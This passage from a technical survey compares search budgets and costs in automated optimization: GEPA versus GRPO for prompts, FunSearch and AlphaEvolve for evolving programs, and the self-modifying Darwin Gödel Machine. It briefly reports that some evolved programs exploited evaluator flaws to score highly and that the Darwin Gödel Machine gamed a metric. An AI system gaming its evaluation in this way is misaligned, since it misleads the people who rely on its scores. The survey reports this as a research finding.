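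Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, leaving the rest of GEPA unchanged. Choosing parents from the Pareto front raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts. Always editing the best candidate raised it by 6.1 points, and keeping the best four, as ProTeGi does, raised it by 5.1. About half of GEPA's gain on these tasks therefore depended on how it chose parents.

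GEPA also has an optional merge step, which combines prompts from two candidates that improved different parts of the system. Merging raised the six-task average by 1.14 points with GPT-4.1 mini and lowered it by 2.45 with Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues blame the timing and number of merges, but *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) points out that they didn't vary either.

### The comparison with GRPO

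Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3 8B. HotpotQA and HoVer require several searches of Wikipedia. IFBench tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its output. In PUPA, the system gets help from an outside model while keeping personal details private. The other two tasks are sets of maths problems. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task.

| Task | Starting prompts | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
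|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher on average. Its largest lead was 19 points, on HotpotQA, which the abstract rounds to 20%.

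The figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts, also in the abstract, comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Over whole runs, GEPA used 3.4 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. The 35-fold figure is a bit generous, because nobody running the search would have known to stop after 678 rollouts. GRPO also ended up slightly below the starting prompts on IFBench, so the comparison is with a training run that didn't help. GEPA gained only 1.7 points there, or about five of the 294 test questions.

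Most of GEPA's average lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, its average lead is only about 0.7 points. HotpotQA and HoVer are both Wikipedia tasks in which the feedback lists the documents the system still has to find, so the results fit the idea that written feedback helps most when it identifies exactly what went wrong.

GRPO scored 6 points higher than GEPA on AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition problems. With five attempts per problem, that is nine answers out of 150. The sample is small, but GRPO's gain over the starting prompts was more than twice GEPA's. One possible reason is that a prompt can give the model an approach to a problem but can't do much to improve its skill at carrying out the solution.

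#### How strong was the GRPO baseline?

Each GRPO step used 48 rollouts, 12 attempts at each of four questions. Over 500 steps that makes exactly 24,000, so GRPO's total excludes the rollouts it used for validation every 20 steps. GEPA's totals include validation, so counting both the same way would make GEPA look more efficient.

Other details suggest that better training might have narrowed the gap. Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They tried several values by hand for the learning rate and two other settings. They write that gradients accumulate for 20 steps before each update. If these are training steps, the whole run made only 25 updates. Three of the tasks had 150 training questions, so GRPO went over the same questions about 13 times. When they trained all the weights on a shorter version of HoVer, GEPA's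 lead was similar, so LoRA probably doesn't explain the result on that task.

The experiment shows that GEPA can make large gains on some tasks with a few thousand rollouts, while this GRPO set-up gained little from 24,000. It doesn't show which method would do better with a larger budget. Agrawal and colleagues cite GRPO runs with hundreds of thousands of rollouts, and they stopped GEPA after roughly as many rollouts as MIPROv2 had used.

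### Where GEPA's rollouts go

GEPA uses most of its rollouts only to score candidates on the selection set. With Qwen3 8B, it needed between 79 and 737 training rollouts to reach its best result. An edit that fails the minibatch test uses six rollouts, three for the parent and three for the edited version. An edit that passes uses 306 if the selection set has 300 examples. GEPA's whole HotpotQA budget therefore covers at most 21 edits that pass.

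The minibatch test needs few rollouts, but its three examples can't reliably distinguish good edits from bad ones. If each rollout were an independent coin toss, an edit that changed nothing would beat its parent about a third of the time. An edit that raised accuracy from 50% to 60% would pass only 44% of the time. The selection set filters out useless edits that pass, using 300 rollouts for each, but good edits that fail the minibatch test are lost.

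Several later methods try to reduce the compute used for validation. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) uses 20 full validations where its GEPA baseline uses 30, and its variants lead in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset. *ROMA* (2026) describes GEPA+, a modified version that converges after 150 scored rollouts, compared with 560 for GEPA. Averaged over five runs, GEPA+ raised accuracy from 62% to 65% on HotpotQA and from 30.0% to 32.3% on AIME-2025. Both papers report on their own methods, but their results indicate that GEPA's standard settings use more evaluations than necessary.

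#### Very small budgets

With only a few hundred rollouts, GEPA can use up its budget before it has tested any edits properly. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six optimizers 250 rollouts each on seven benchmarks and five models. GEPA returned its starting prompt unchanged in 86% of runs. Its average score was 59.9%, compared with 59.0% for the starting prompt, 61.0% for MIPROv2 and 61.5% for OPRO. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, with budgets about 7 to 28 times larger, GEPA beat MIPROv2 by seven points on Qwen3 8B. The models and tasks differ between the two studies, but the best prompt optimizer seems to depend on the budget. A smaller selection set would probably help GEPA when rollouts are scarce.

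Liu and colleagues' own method, BudgetAPO, has no separate validation stage. It runs the starting prompt on 16 examples to measure how much the scores vary, and then sets the number of examples for every later test to

s = (σ / τ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and τ the standard error it aims for, 0.10 by default. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, σ was 0.48, which gives about 23 examples. On a task with steadier scores it uses the minimum of 10 and can afford more rounds of edits. BudgetAPO averaged 63.5% and returned the starting prompt in 13% of runs. With one of the models, GEPA needed five times as many rollouts to match the score that BudgetAPO reached with 100.

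### Does written feedback explain the gains?

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with TextGrad and Trace, two other optimizers that revise prompts from written feedback. With GPT-4.1 mini, all had similar rollout budgets, and TextGrad and Trace received the same feedback as GEPA, apart from some comments on individual parts of the system. GEPA improved on the starting prompts by 12.2 points, TextGrad by 6.1 and Trace by 3.3. MIPROv2, which selects by score alone, gained 5.6. So written feedback didn't by itself give TextGrad or Trace a clear advantage over a good search based on scores.

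More detailed feedback can slow GEPA down. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) used GEPA to write prompts that remove personal information from text while keeping the text useful. With the same number of rollouts, simple feedback gave a score of about 0.69 on one task, while rich feedback gave about 0.56. On the other task, both reached similar scores, but rich feedback took longer. A long explanation may give the reflecting model more details to fix without showing which ones matter.

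Feedback seems most useful when it contains facts the model doesn't have. In a preliminary experiment, Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write code for an AMD chip designed to run neural networks. GEPA's feedback included compiler errors and relevant passages from technical manuals. With GEPA, the code used 30.5% of the chip's vector capacity on average. An agent that could look up the manuals reached 16.3% without prompt optimization and 19.0% with MIPROv2.

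### Later tests of GEPA

Agrawal and colleagues partly attribute GEPA's results to recent models being better at following instructions and reflecting on their mistakes. Kulin and colleagues tested GEPA with two older models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, and found much smaller differences. With each model, GEPA's average score across five datasets was about one point higher than that of the best of APE, OPRO and EvoPrompt.

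*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that an evolved prompt raised DeepSeek's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. The prompt told the model to output only the final answer in a box, which also cut the average response time by 30%. The paper notes that this single optimization run doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

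GEPA helps less when the starting prompt already does well. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) found no improvement on AMC, another set of competition problems, where the starting prompt already scored close to the maximum, and a hand-written prompt did slightly better. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B started at 39.3% on validation and reached 92.3% with GEPA, with a limit of 6,000 calls per run. The team success rate on new episodes was 77.1%, although that is a different measure.

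#### Lessons that don't transfer

A prompt can store lessons about particular examples as well as general advice. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used GEPA on an agent that works in a computer terminal. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first set of tasks and to 195 after the second. Much of the new text was lessons about named tasks, and the prompt from the first set made the agent worse on later tasks. GEPA's standard instructions may contribute to this, since they tell the reflecting model to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and include it.

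Transfer between models looks better. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had found for Qwen3 8B and used them with GPT-4.1 mini on the same six tasks. The prompts raised its average by 9 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 mini itself.

#### When prompts may not be enough

Some tasks are hard for both written-feedback optimizers and reinforcement learning. *p1* (2026) compared GEPA with a reinforcement-learning method for finding better prompts. On mixed reasoning problems, neither changed the base model's performance much when using the full training set. On IFBench, they performed about equally well.

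*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) used GEPA to improve Qwen3 8B at noughts and crosses. The model's rating rose, but its play became much more repetitive. In 200 games against a simple rule-based opponent, the number of distinct games fell from 96 to 6. The paper concludes that better play requires changes to the weights. The GEPA run supports this only indirectly, because a weak result from one prompt search doesn't show how well training would work.

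A larger prompt-search budget doesn't necessarily help either. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) tested running GEPA before reinforcement learning on a hard version of HoVer. Final accuracy was 18.7% after one ordinary GEPA run and 18.5% after a run with a larger budget, matching that of a method that repeats GEPA throughout training. Neither result beat reinforcement learning alone.

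## Evolving programs: FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and their successors

GEPA and the other prompt optimizers use most of their budget running a language model to see how well each prompt works. When the candidate is a program, the language model only has to write it, and an ordinary computer can run it and measure the result. Depending on what the program does, evaluating it can take almost no compute or far more than writing it. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) wrote millions of short functions with a small model and tested each for a few seconds. Its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) writes thousands of longer programs with stronger models and can test each for hours.

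### FunSearch

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, built FunSearch for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Their main example is the cap set problem. It uses lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and the task is to choose as many lists as possible so that no three of them add up to a list of zeros, where multiples of 3 count as 0. Such a selection is called a cap set. For n = 2, the largest cap set contains four of the nine possible lists. For n = 8 there are 6,561 lists, too many to try every selection, and mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to n = 6.

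To find cap sets, FunSearch evolves a function that assigns a priority to every list, rather than asking the model for the set itself. A person first writes the rest of the program, a fixed skeleton that goes through the lists from highest to lowest priority and adds each one that doesn't break the rule. The function initially returns 0 for every list. The evaluator runs the whole program and scores it by the size of the resulting set.

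The search then repeats these steps:

1. It picks one of ten islands, which are separate populations of programs, and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts the two functions into a prompt, lower score first, numbers them as versions 0 and 1, and adds the opening line of version 2.
3. The model continues the text by writing version 2. It does this four times for each prompt.
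4. An evaluator runs each new function inside the skeleton, with a limit of 30 seconds and 2 GB of memory for cap sets. The search discards programs that crash, run out of time or give an invalid set.
5. The remaining programs join the island with their scores.

Every four hours, FunSearch clears the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from a copy of one of the best programs on the other islands. This gives an unusual idea a few hours to develop before it has to compete with the leading ones.

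The proposer was Codey, a code model based on PaLM 2. Romera-Paredes and colleagues preferred a fast model to a slower, better one. Their results took on the order of a million samples, where each sample is one program written by the model.

#### The cost of one run

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* estimates the cost of one large run. The run searched for an admissible set, a related object that mathematicians use to build large cap sets in high dimensions, and it generated about two million programs. Repeating it with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, would take 15 A100 chips and five CPU servers for two days. Each server runs 32 evaluators. On Google Cloud this would cost $800 to $1,400 and use 250 to 500 kWh of energy. More figures follow by arithmetic:

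- programs per hour: 2,000,000 / 48 ≈ 42,000
- chip time for the model: 15 × 48 = 720 hours
- CPU time for evaluation: 5 × 32 × 48 = 7,680 hours, or at most 14 seconds per program
- cost per program: 0.04 to 0.07 cents

At an A100's peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, 720 hours would come to about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. The true figure must be much lower, since chips run far below their peak speed when generating text one token at a time. The upper bound is about 10,000 times the estimate for the EvoPrompt run in the first section.

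The dollar figure is for a run of the same size, which might not give the same result. FunSearch found the full admissible set in two of five runs with Codey and none of five with StarCoder, though with StarCoder it still found sets large enough to improve on the previous best bound.

#### Failed runs and missing parts

The cap set record was harder to reach. FunSearch found a set of 512 lists for n = 8, larger than any known before, in 4 of 140 runs, or one in 35. If each of those runs had cost as much as the admissible-set run, one success would have cost $28,000 to $49,000. The supplement doesn't give a cost for the cap set runs, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a single run can cost far less than a success. Online bin packing was much easier. All ten runs found a better rule than the two standard ones. The evolved rules used on average 0.44% more bins than the theoretical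 minimum, compared with 3.90% and 4.20% for the standard rules.

In the supplement, Romera-Paredes and colleagues also report runs with parts of the system removed. With a single island, without the skeleton, or without feeding good programs back into the prompt, no run found the full admissible set. With one earlier program per prompt instead of two, one run in five did, which is too close to two in five to mean much. When they replaced the language model with random edits to the code, the sets found were still at least 240 elements short of the full 3,003 after more than 50 million programs.

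A conventional solver did worse than FunSearch despite a large budget. For each size of admissible set, Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran 1,024 copies of the solver for at least 50 hours each, a total of more than 51,000 hours. Without hand-written hints, it solved only the smallest of five sizes, while FunSearch solved four. FunSearch solved the fifth after people read one of its programs, noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically, and limited the search to symmetric sets. This made the search space much smaller, but the symmetry would have been difficult to notice if the search had returned only a list of numbers.

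*Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) also reports that more expensive models brought no consistent benefit in FunSearch applications. This is probably because the model writes a short function from a prompt that contains little except earlier functions, so a stronger model has few chances to do anything different.

### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) changed nearly every part of this design. The user marks which blocks of code may change. The marked code can be hundreds of lines long, in any programming language, and can include several functions that work together.

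The proposer usually writes diffs, because rewriting hundreds of lines for every candidate would waste tokens and risk breaking code that works. Each diff quotes a passage from the current program and gives its replacement. In one example, where the program trains an image classifier, the proposer first explains in a few sentences why its changes should help. It then writes one diff that adds three blocks of layers to the network and another that changes the training algorithm.

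AlphaEvolve's prompts contain much more information than FunSearch's. They include several earlier programs with their scores and outputs, and the user can add instructions, equations or whole research papers. AlphaEvolve can also evolve some of the instructions it gives the proposer, much as Promptbreeder evolves mutation prompts. The faster model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produces most of the candidates, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes a better one.

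To reduce evaluation time, AlphaEvolve can use a cascade of increasingly hard tests, in which a candidate moves on only if it does well enough on the earlier ones. Suppose the full test takes 10 hours, a quick test takes 6 minutes, and one candidate in ten passes the quick test. 1,000 candidates then need 100 hours of quick tests and 1,000 hours of full tests, compared with 10,000 hours without the cascade. APE filtered its instructions in a similar way in 2022.

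The evaluator can also return several scores, such as speed and accuracy. Novikov and colleagues found that using several scores often helps even when the user cares about only one. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to be built differently, and so give the proposer a wider range of examples.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method, based on an algorithm from 1969, takes 49. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that look for multiplication methods, and the successful program came from 15 successive changes to a simple starting program. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best existing result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

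Google also applied AlphaEvolve to its own computers. It found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and faster code for one operation that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. At that scale, a small improvement can pay for an expensive search, which may be one reason to build a system that allows hours of testing per candidate.

### Fewer samples, longer evaluations

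Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems in a table, which in slightly shortened form reads:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples | Millions | Thousands are enough |
| Evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one CPU | Can take hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
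| Models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Benefits from the strongest models |
| Prompt | Earlier solutions only | Rich context and feedback |
| Metrics | One | Can be several |

AlphaEvolve needs about a thousandth as many samples as FunSearch, so it can test each candidate for longer. Novikov and colleagues write that it can feasibly use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate one candidate.

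The table gives limits and typical behaviour, so multiplying its rows together can produce misleading totals. A million evaluations of 20 minutes each would take FunSearch's 150 evaluators three months, but in the admissible-set run the average evaluation took at most 14 seconds.

The next table shows how the totals could change. The first column uses the published FunSearch run plus an assumed 1,000 tokens per sample. The other two columns are made up, with sample counts and evaluation times in the range Novikov and colleagues describe.

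| | FunSearch run | Few samples, short tests | Few samples, long tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 2,000,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Tokens per sample | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Active parameters | 15 billion | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Model compute | 6 × 10^19 FLOP | 5 × 10^19 FLOP | 5 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Evaluation per sample | 14 seconds | 1,000 seconds | 100 hours |
| Total evaluation | 7,680 hours | 1,400 hours | 500,000 hours |

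The two newer searches use 400 times fewer samples than FunSearch, but their model compute is about the same because each sample takes over 300 times as much. Total evaluation time falls by more than 80% with short tests and rises 65-fold with long ones. The increase in compute would be larger if the long tests ran on accelerators, since an accelerator performs far more operations per hour than a CPU core. A search with 5,000 samples matches the FunSearch run's total evaluation time when each evaluation takes about an hour and a half.

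People outside Google can't work out the search budgets for AlphaEvolve's main results. The main text of the white paper doesn't give the number of samples, tokens or evaluation hours used for the matrix multiplication result, or what it cost. Novikov and colleagues plot progress against compute when they test AlphaEvolve with parts removed, but only as a percentage of a full budget whose size they don't give. Google hasn't published the sizes of the Gemini models either. The number of samples has clearly fallen since FunSearch, but whether total compute for a typical result has risen is still unknown.

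### Costs in a large mathematical study

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful public information on the resources AlphaEvolve needs. They tried the system on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short of it in others. Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average.

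For most problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a solution. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and its score is the best result it finds. A single model call can start a search through millions of constructions. At 100 seconds each, 1,000 such programs take only about 28 hours of CPU time but could try billions of constructions. The number of programs is therefore a poor measure of how many possible solutions the whole system has tried.

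Georgiev and colleagues ran the search with between 2 and 20 parallel threads on a problem about the overlap between a function and shifted copies of itself. Runs with 20 threads beat the published bound much sooner but needed more model calls, probably because parallel threads write many of their programs before they can use one another's results. Running a few threads for longer took the fewest model calls.

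On the same problem, calling a weak model many times was the cheapest way to beat the published bound. The strong model cost 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token, while the weak model needed only about twice as many calls. If the calls were of similar length, the strong model would have cost 7 to 15 times as much overall. The language model calls cost a few dollars in total, excluding CPU time for evaluation.

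That result doesn't carry over to harder problems. The cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions for Nikodym sets, a kind of set in geometry over finite number systems, and the gap in the number of calls tended to grow with difficulty. Some runs did better when a weaker model wrote part of the programs than when the strong model wrote everything, perhaps because the weaker model's suggestions were more varied.

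Human help also made a large difference. On one version of the Nikodym problem, AlphaEvolve's constructions were clearly worse than the best known ones. Georgiev and colleagues then reran it after telling it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it. Its results improved at once and eventually matched the known size, up to lower-order terms. Experts in a problem also got much better results than other users. The usual units of search budget don't count hints like this, though a hint can help more than a great many extra samples.

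The evaluator also needs expert attention, because some programs got high scores by exploiting its flaws (discussed in a later section).

### AlphaEvolve as a product

By 2026 Google was using AlphaEvolve well beyond mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. It also found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, in two days instead of months of human work. It reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. Outside computing, it raised from 14% to over 88% the share of cases in which a neural network finds a workable plan for an electricity grid. The article gives no search budgets for any of these results, and the figures all come from Google and its partners.

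Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, quote a number of early users, three of whom say how many programs they tried:

| User | Task | Candidates | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Training a large model | Nearly 6,000 | Twice the throughput |
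| Old Dominion University | Models of ageing and mortality | About 500 | 19% better score for one model |
| Coolblue | Forecasting demand | 200 | Over 5% better forecast |

Klarna's search lasted three weeks, so it tried about 12 programs an hour, compared with about 42,000 an hour for FunSearch. Klarna was speeding up the training of a machine-learning model, so each test may well have involved some training, but Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius don't report how much compute the search used.

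The service's settings also suit small searches. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, a run stops after 100 programs by default, and users can raise the limit to 100,000, which is 5% of the FunSearch run above. A run can last up to seven days. Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* recommends starting with about 100 programs and going up to thousands for hard problems. If there is no clear trend after about 1,550 programs, it advises pausing to revise the problem description or the scoring.

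The compute used per sample is changing too. Users can choose up to two models. The default was Gemini 3.5 Flash until late September 2026, then Gemini 3.8 Flash for four weeks, and since October 26 it has been Gemini 4 Argon, which Google introduced as its new frontier model. Two runs of 100 programs with default settings, started a month apart, could therefore differ a lot in compute.

Google's servers generate the candidate programs and users test them on their own machines, so Google's bill covers only part of the search. In one Google tutorial, the user's computer scores 10 candidate programs for packing circles into a square. Google charges only for generating them, and the tutorial doesn't give the price per candidate. In *Evolving LLM fine-tuning hyperparameters with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, a default run has only 20 candidates, but each one requires training a language model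 for 200 steps on a GPU. Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested its candidates on Frontier, one of the world's largest supercomputers.

Users also have to build the evaluator, which InfoQ (2026) describes as substantial work, since the evaluator has to cover every property that matters. This takes skilled people's time, which the budget also leaves out.

### Small budgets in open research

Researchers outside Google have built similar open-source systems, and their published runs are usually much smaller. OpenEvolve follows AlphaEvolve's general design, and its bin-packing runs described in the first section had at most 180 candidates. ExpEvolve's comparison used about 200 programs per run.

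ShinkaEvolve, which Robert Lange and colleagues at the company Sakana AI released in 2025, reached a record for packing 26 circles into a square with only 150 samples. It makes three changes to the loop:

- When it picks a parent, it considers both the program's score and how many new programs have already come from it, so a strong program that the search has rarely used gets a better chance.
- It compares each new program with those in the archive before running it, and rejects near-copies.
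- It chooses among several language models with a bandit rule, like the one ProTeGi uses to choose prompts, and gives more work to the models whose programs have improved on their parents.

The second change saves evaluations but not model calls, because the system rejects a program only after the model has written it. This saves a lot of time when a test takes hours on a GPU. For circle packing, where tests are quick, the main benefit is a more varied archive.

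The 150 samples are hard to compare with AlphaEvolve's thousands. AlphaEvolve had raised the record for the total of the circles' radii from 2.634 to 2.6358 a few months earlier, but Google hasn't said how many samples that took. Lange and colleagues also already knew that such a score was possible. The 150 samples come from one successful run, and the total can be much larger when a result takes several runs, as it did with FunSearch's 140 attempts at the cap set record.

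AgenticEvolve and EvoAlloc, described in the first section, save in other ways. AgenticEvolve's agent tests its ideas before submitting them, so a run had only 90 candidates, but whether it cost less than OpenEvolve depended on the model. EvoAlloc reduces testing by stopping some evaluations partway.

None of these budgets is large enough to show much about long searches. Klarna's run had about 30 times as many candidates as a typical open-source run, and Google recommends thousands for hard problems. Published results for the open systems are mostly on tasks such as circle packing and bin packing, where a good program can appear early and a test takes seconds or minutes. It is also unclear how much evolution adds on such tasks over asking a model for many independent programs, a question covered in a later section.

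## Evolving an agent's own scaffold

Scaffold searches try few candidates because testing each one means running the whole agent on many tasks. On each coding task, the agent has to read files, run commands, edit code and check the result, so testing accounts for most of the cost of these searches on coding tasks. By comparison, an ordinary processor can test a circle-packing program in seconds.

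*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes three earlier systems of this kind. In STOP (Self-Taught Optimizer, 2023), one agent writes other agents and is updated according to how well they perform. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems, 2024), the writer never changes. It writes an agent, tests it on a benchmark and uses the results when it writes the next one. In Gödel Agent (2024), the system that solves the tasks also rewrites itself. Zhang and colleagues spent about $10,000 running an ADAS-style search on a hard coding benchmark as a baseline for their own system.

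### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would help. In practice, nobody can prove this even for a simple change, such as adding a tool for running tests, which might help one model and hinder another. Instead of proving that a change would help, the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and runs the new agent on a benchmark.

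The search starts from one coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights and two tools. One tool runs shell commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. Each new agent comes from these steps:

1. The search picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
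3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it then solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two, it attempts another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can edit code, even when it scores lower than its parent.

Rewriting an agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at the benchmark should also get better at step 3. In this sense, the system improves itself, though the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stay fixed.

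The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n the number of its working children. An agent that solves 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to be picked. No agent's chance ever falls to zero unless it solves every task.

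Zhang and colleagues ran the search on SWE-bench Verified for 80 iterations, creating one new agent in each. In each task, the agent must fix a described problem in a real software project, and hidden tests check the fix. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best verified open-source agent written by humans scored 51.0% with the same model on the same 200 tasks. On Polyglot, a set of smaller tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% with o3-mini.

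The changes that helped were ordinary engineering. The evolved agent can view a range of lines and replace a single passage, whereas the original had to overwrite the whole file. It also makes several attempts at a task and has a model pick the best one. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

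Some of the gains carry over to other models. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% in the scaffold evolved on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% in the original. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini helped other models much less, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%.

In step 2, o1 also sees the benchmark's hidden tests for the failed task, so its proposals could in principle leak answers. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this, though a later section describes a case in which the system did game a metric.

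### Where the money goes

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, or nearly $6 per task. Writing and testing a program in FunSearch cost at most 0.07 cents, so $350 would have paid for at least 500,000 programs.

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a modest number of rollouts. About 51% of its new agents, or 41 of 80, could still edit code. If those 41 attempted 60 tasks each and the other 39 attempted 10, the total is 2,850 rollouts, plus 140 for each agent that reached the last stage. That is similar to GEPA, a prompt optimizer that uses relatively few rollouts (3,936 per task on average), and far below the roughly 419,000 in a full OPRO run. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore costs so much because each rollout is long.

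By the same rough arithmetic, testing 41 agents on 60 tasks comes to about $14,400, and testing the others on 10 tasks each adds another $2,300. The remaining $5,000 or so would have to cover the last stage, at about $800 per agent, and the calls that diagnose and rewrite agents. Some of it probably also went on evaluating later agents that were more expensive to run than the first one, since a scaffold search can produce agents that make several attempts at each task and so use more tokens.

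Testing in stages saves money. Without the first stage, the 39 agents that couldn't edit code would have attempted 50 more tasks each, at a total cost of about $11,000. But small tests are noisy, so the best of 41 scores is likely to be inflated by luck, as in prompt search. The extra 140 tasks only partly correct this, because the final score still includes the original 60.

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, also found that evaluation accounts for most of the cost, both in their own system and in their version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Together the two papers show how much the price of testing one agent depends on the benchmark and the model:

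| Benchmark | Model | Cost of 60 tasks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $370 | Weng and colleagues |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $350 | Zhang and colleagues |
| SWE-bench | Claude Haiku 4.5 | $120 | Weng and colleagues |
| Polyglot | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $60 | Weng and colleagues |
| Polyglot | Claude Haiku 4.5 | $20 | Weng and colleagues |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | $5 | Zhang and colleagues |

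The most expensive test costs 74 times as much as the cheapest for the same number of rollouts, so a budget stated as "80 agents" could mean several hundred dollars of testing or nearly $30,000.

### Did the extra spending produce the gain?

Zhang and colleagues compared the full method with three reduced versions. One always uses the original agent to write new agents, as ADAS does. Another has no archive and always modifies the latest working agent. The third always picks the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

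| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Cost on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% | about $22,000 |
| Original agent writes all the others | 39.0% | 28.0% | about $10,000 |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | about $10,000 |
| Always the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |

(The Polyglot scores here come from a 50-task sample, so they differ from the full-benchmark result above.)

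The full method cost more than twice as much as either of the two baselines with a known price, so its lead could partly reflect the extra money. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods over the same number of iterations, but the full method cost more because more of its agents worked and went on to the longer tests. In each of the two cheaper baselines, only 32.5% of new agents could edit code, or 26 of 80 if the runs were equally long. By that count, the full method had 15 more working agents. Each of them went on to attempt 50 more tasks, which accounts for about $4,400 of the $12,000 difference. Last-stage tests and more expensive agents probably explain much of the rest.

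The comparison would be fairer if the baselines had also run until they had spent $22,000. At their average cost, another $12,000 would have paid for nearly 100 more iterations. The version without an archive had gained only 3 points in total, so it seems very unlikely that more iterations would have closed a 27-point gap. The outcome is less clear for the ADAS-style version, which had gained 19 points. Zhang and colleagues report that its progress tapered off early, and they argue that a method that keeps improving is worth a higher price than one that stalls. They are probably right, but showing it would take a longer baseline run.

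The evidence is therefore stronger for the archive than for self-modification. The Polyglot results give some support to both, because three runs of the full method averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, compared with 28.0% for the ADAS-style version. Testing a longer baseline run on Polyglot would cost only a few hundred dollars, at $5 per agent.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

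An agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, explain how an earlier system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, deals with this. It rates an agent by the pooled results of the agent and everything descended from it:

CMP = S / (S + F)

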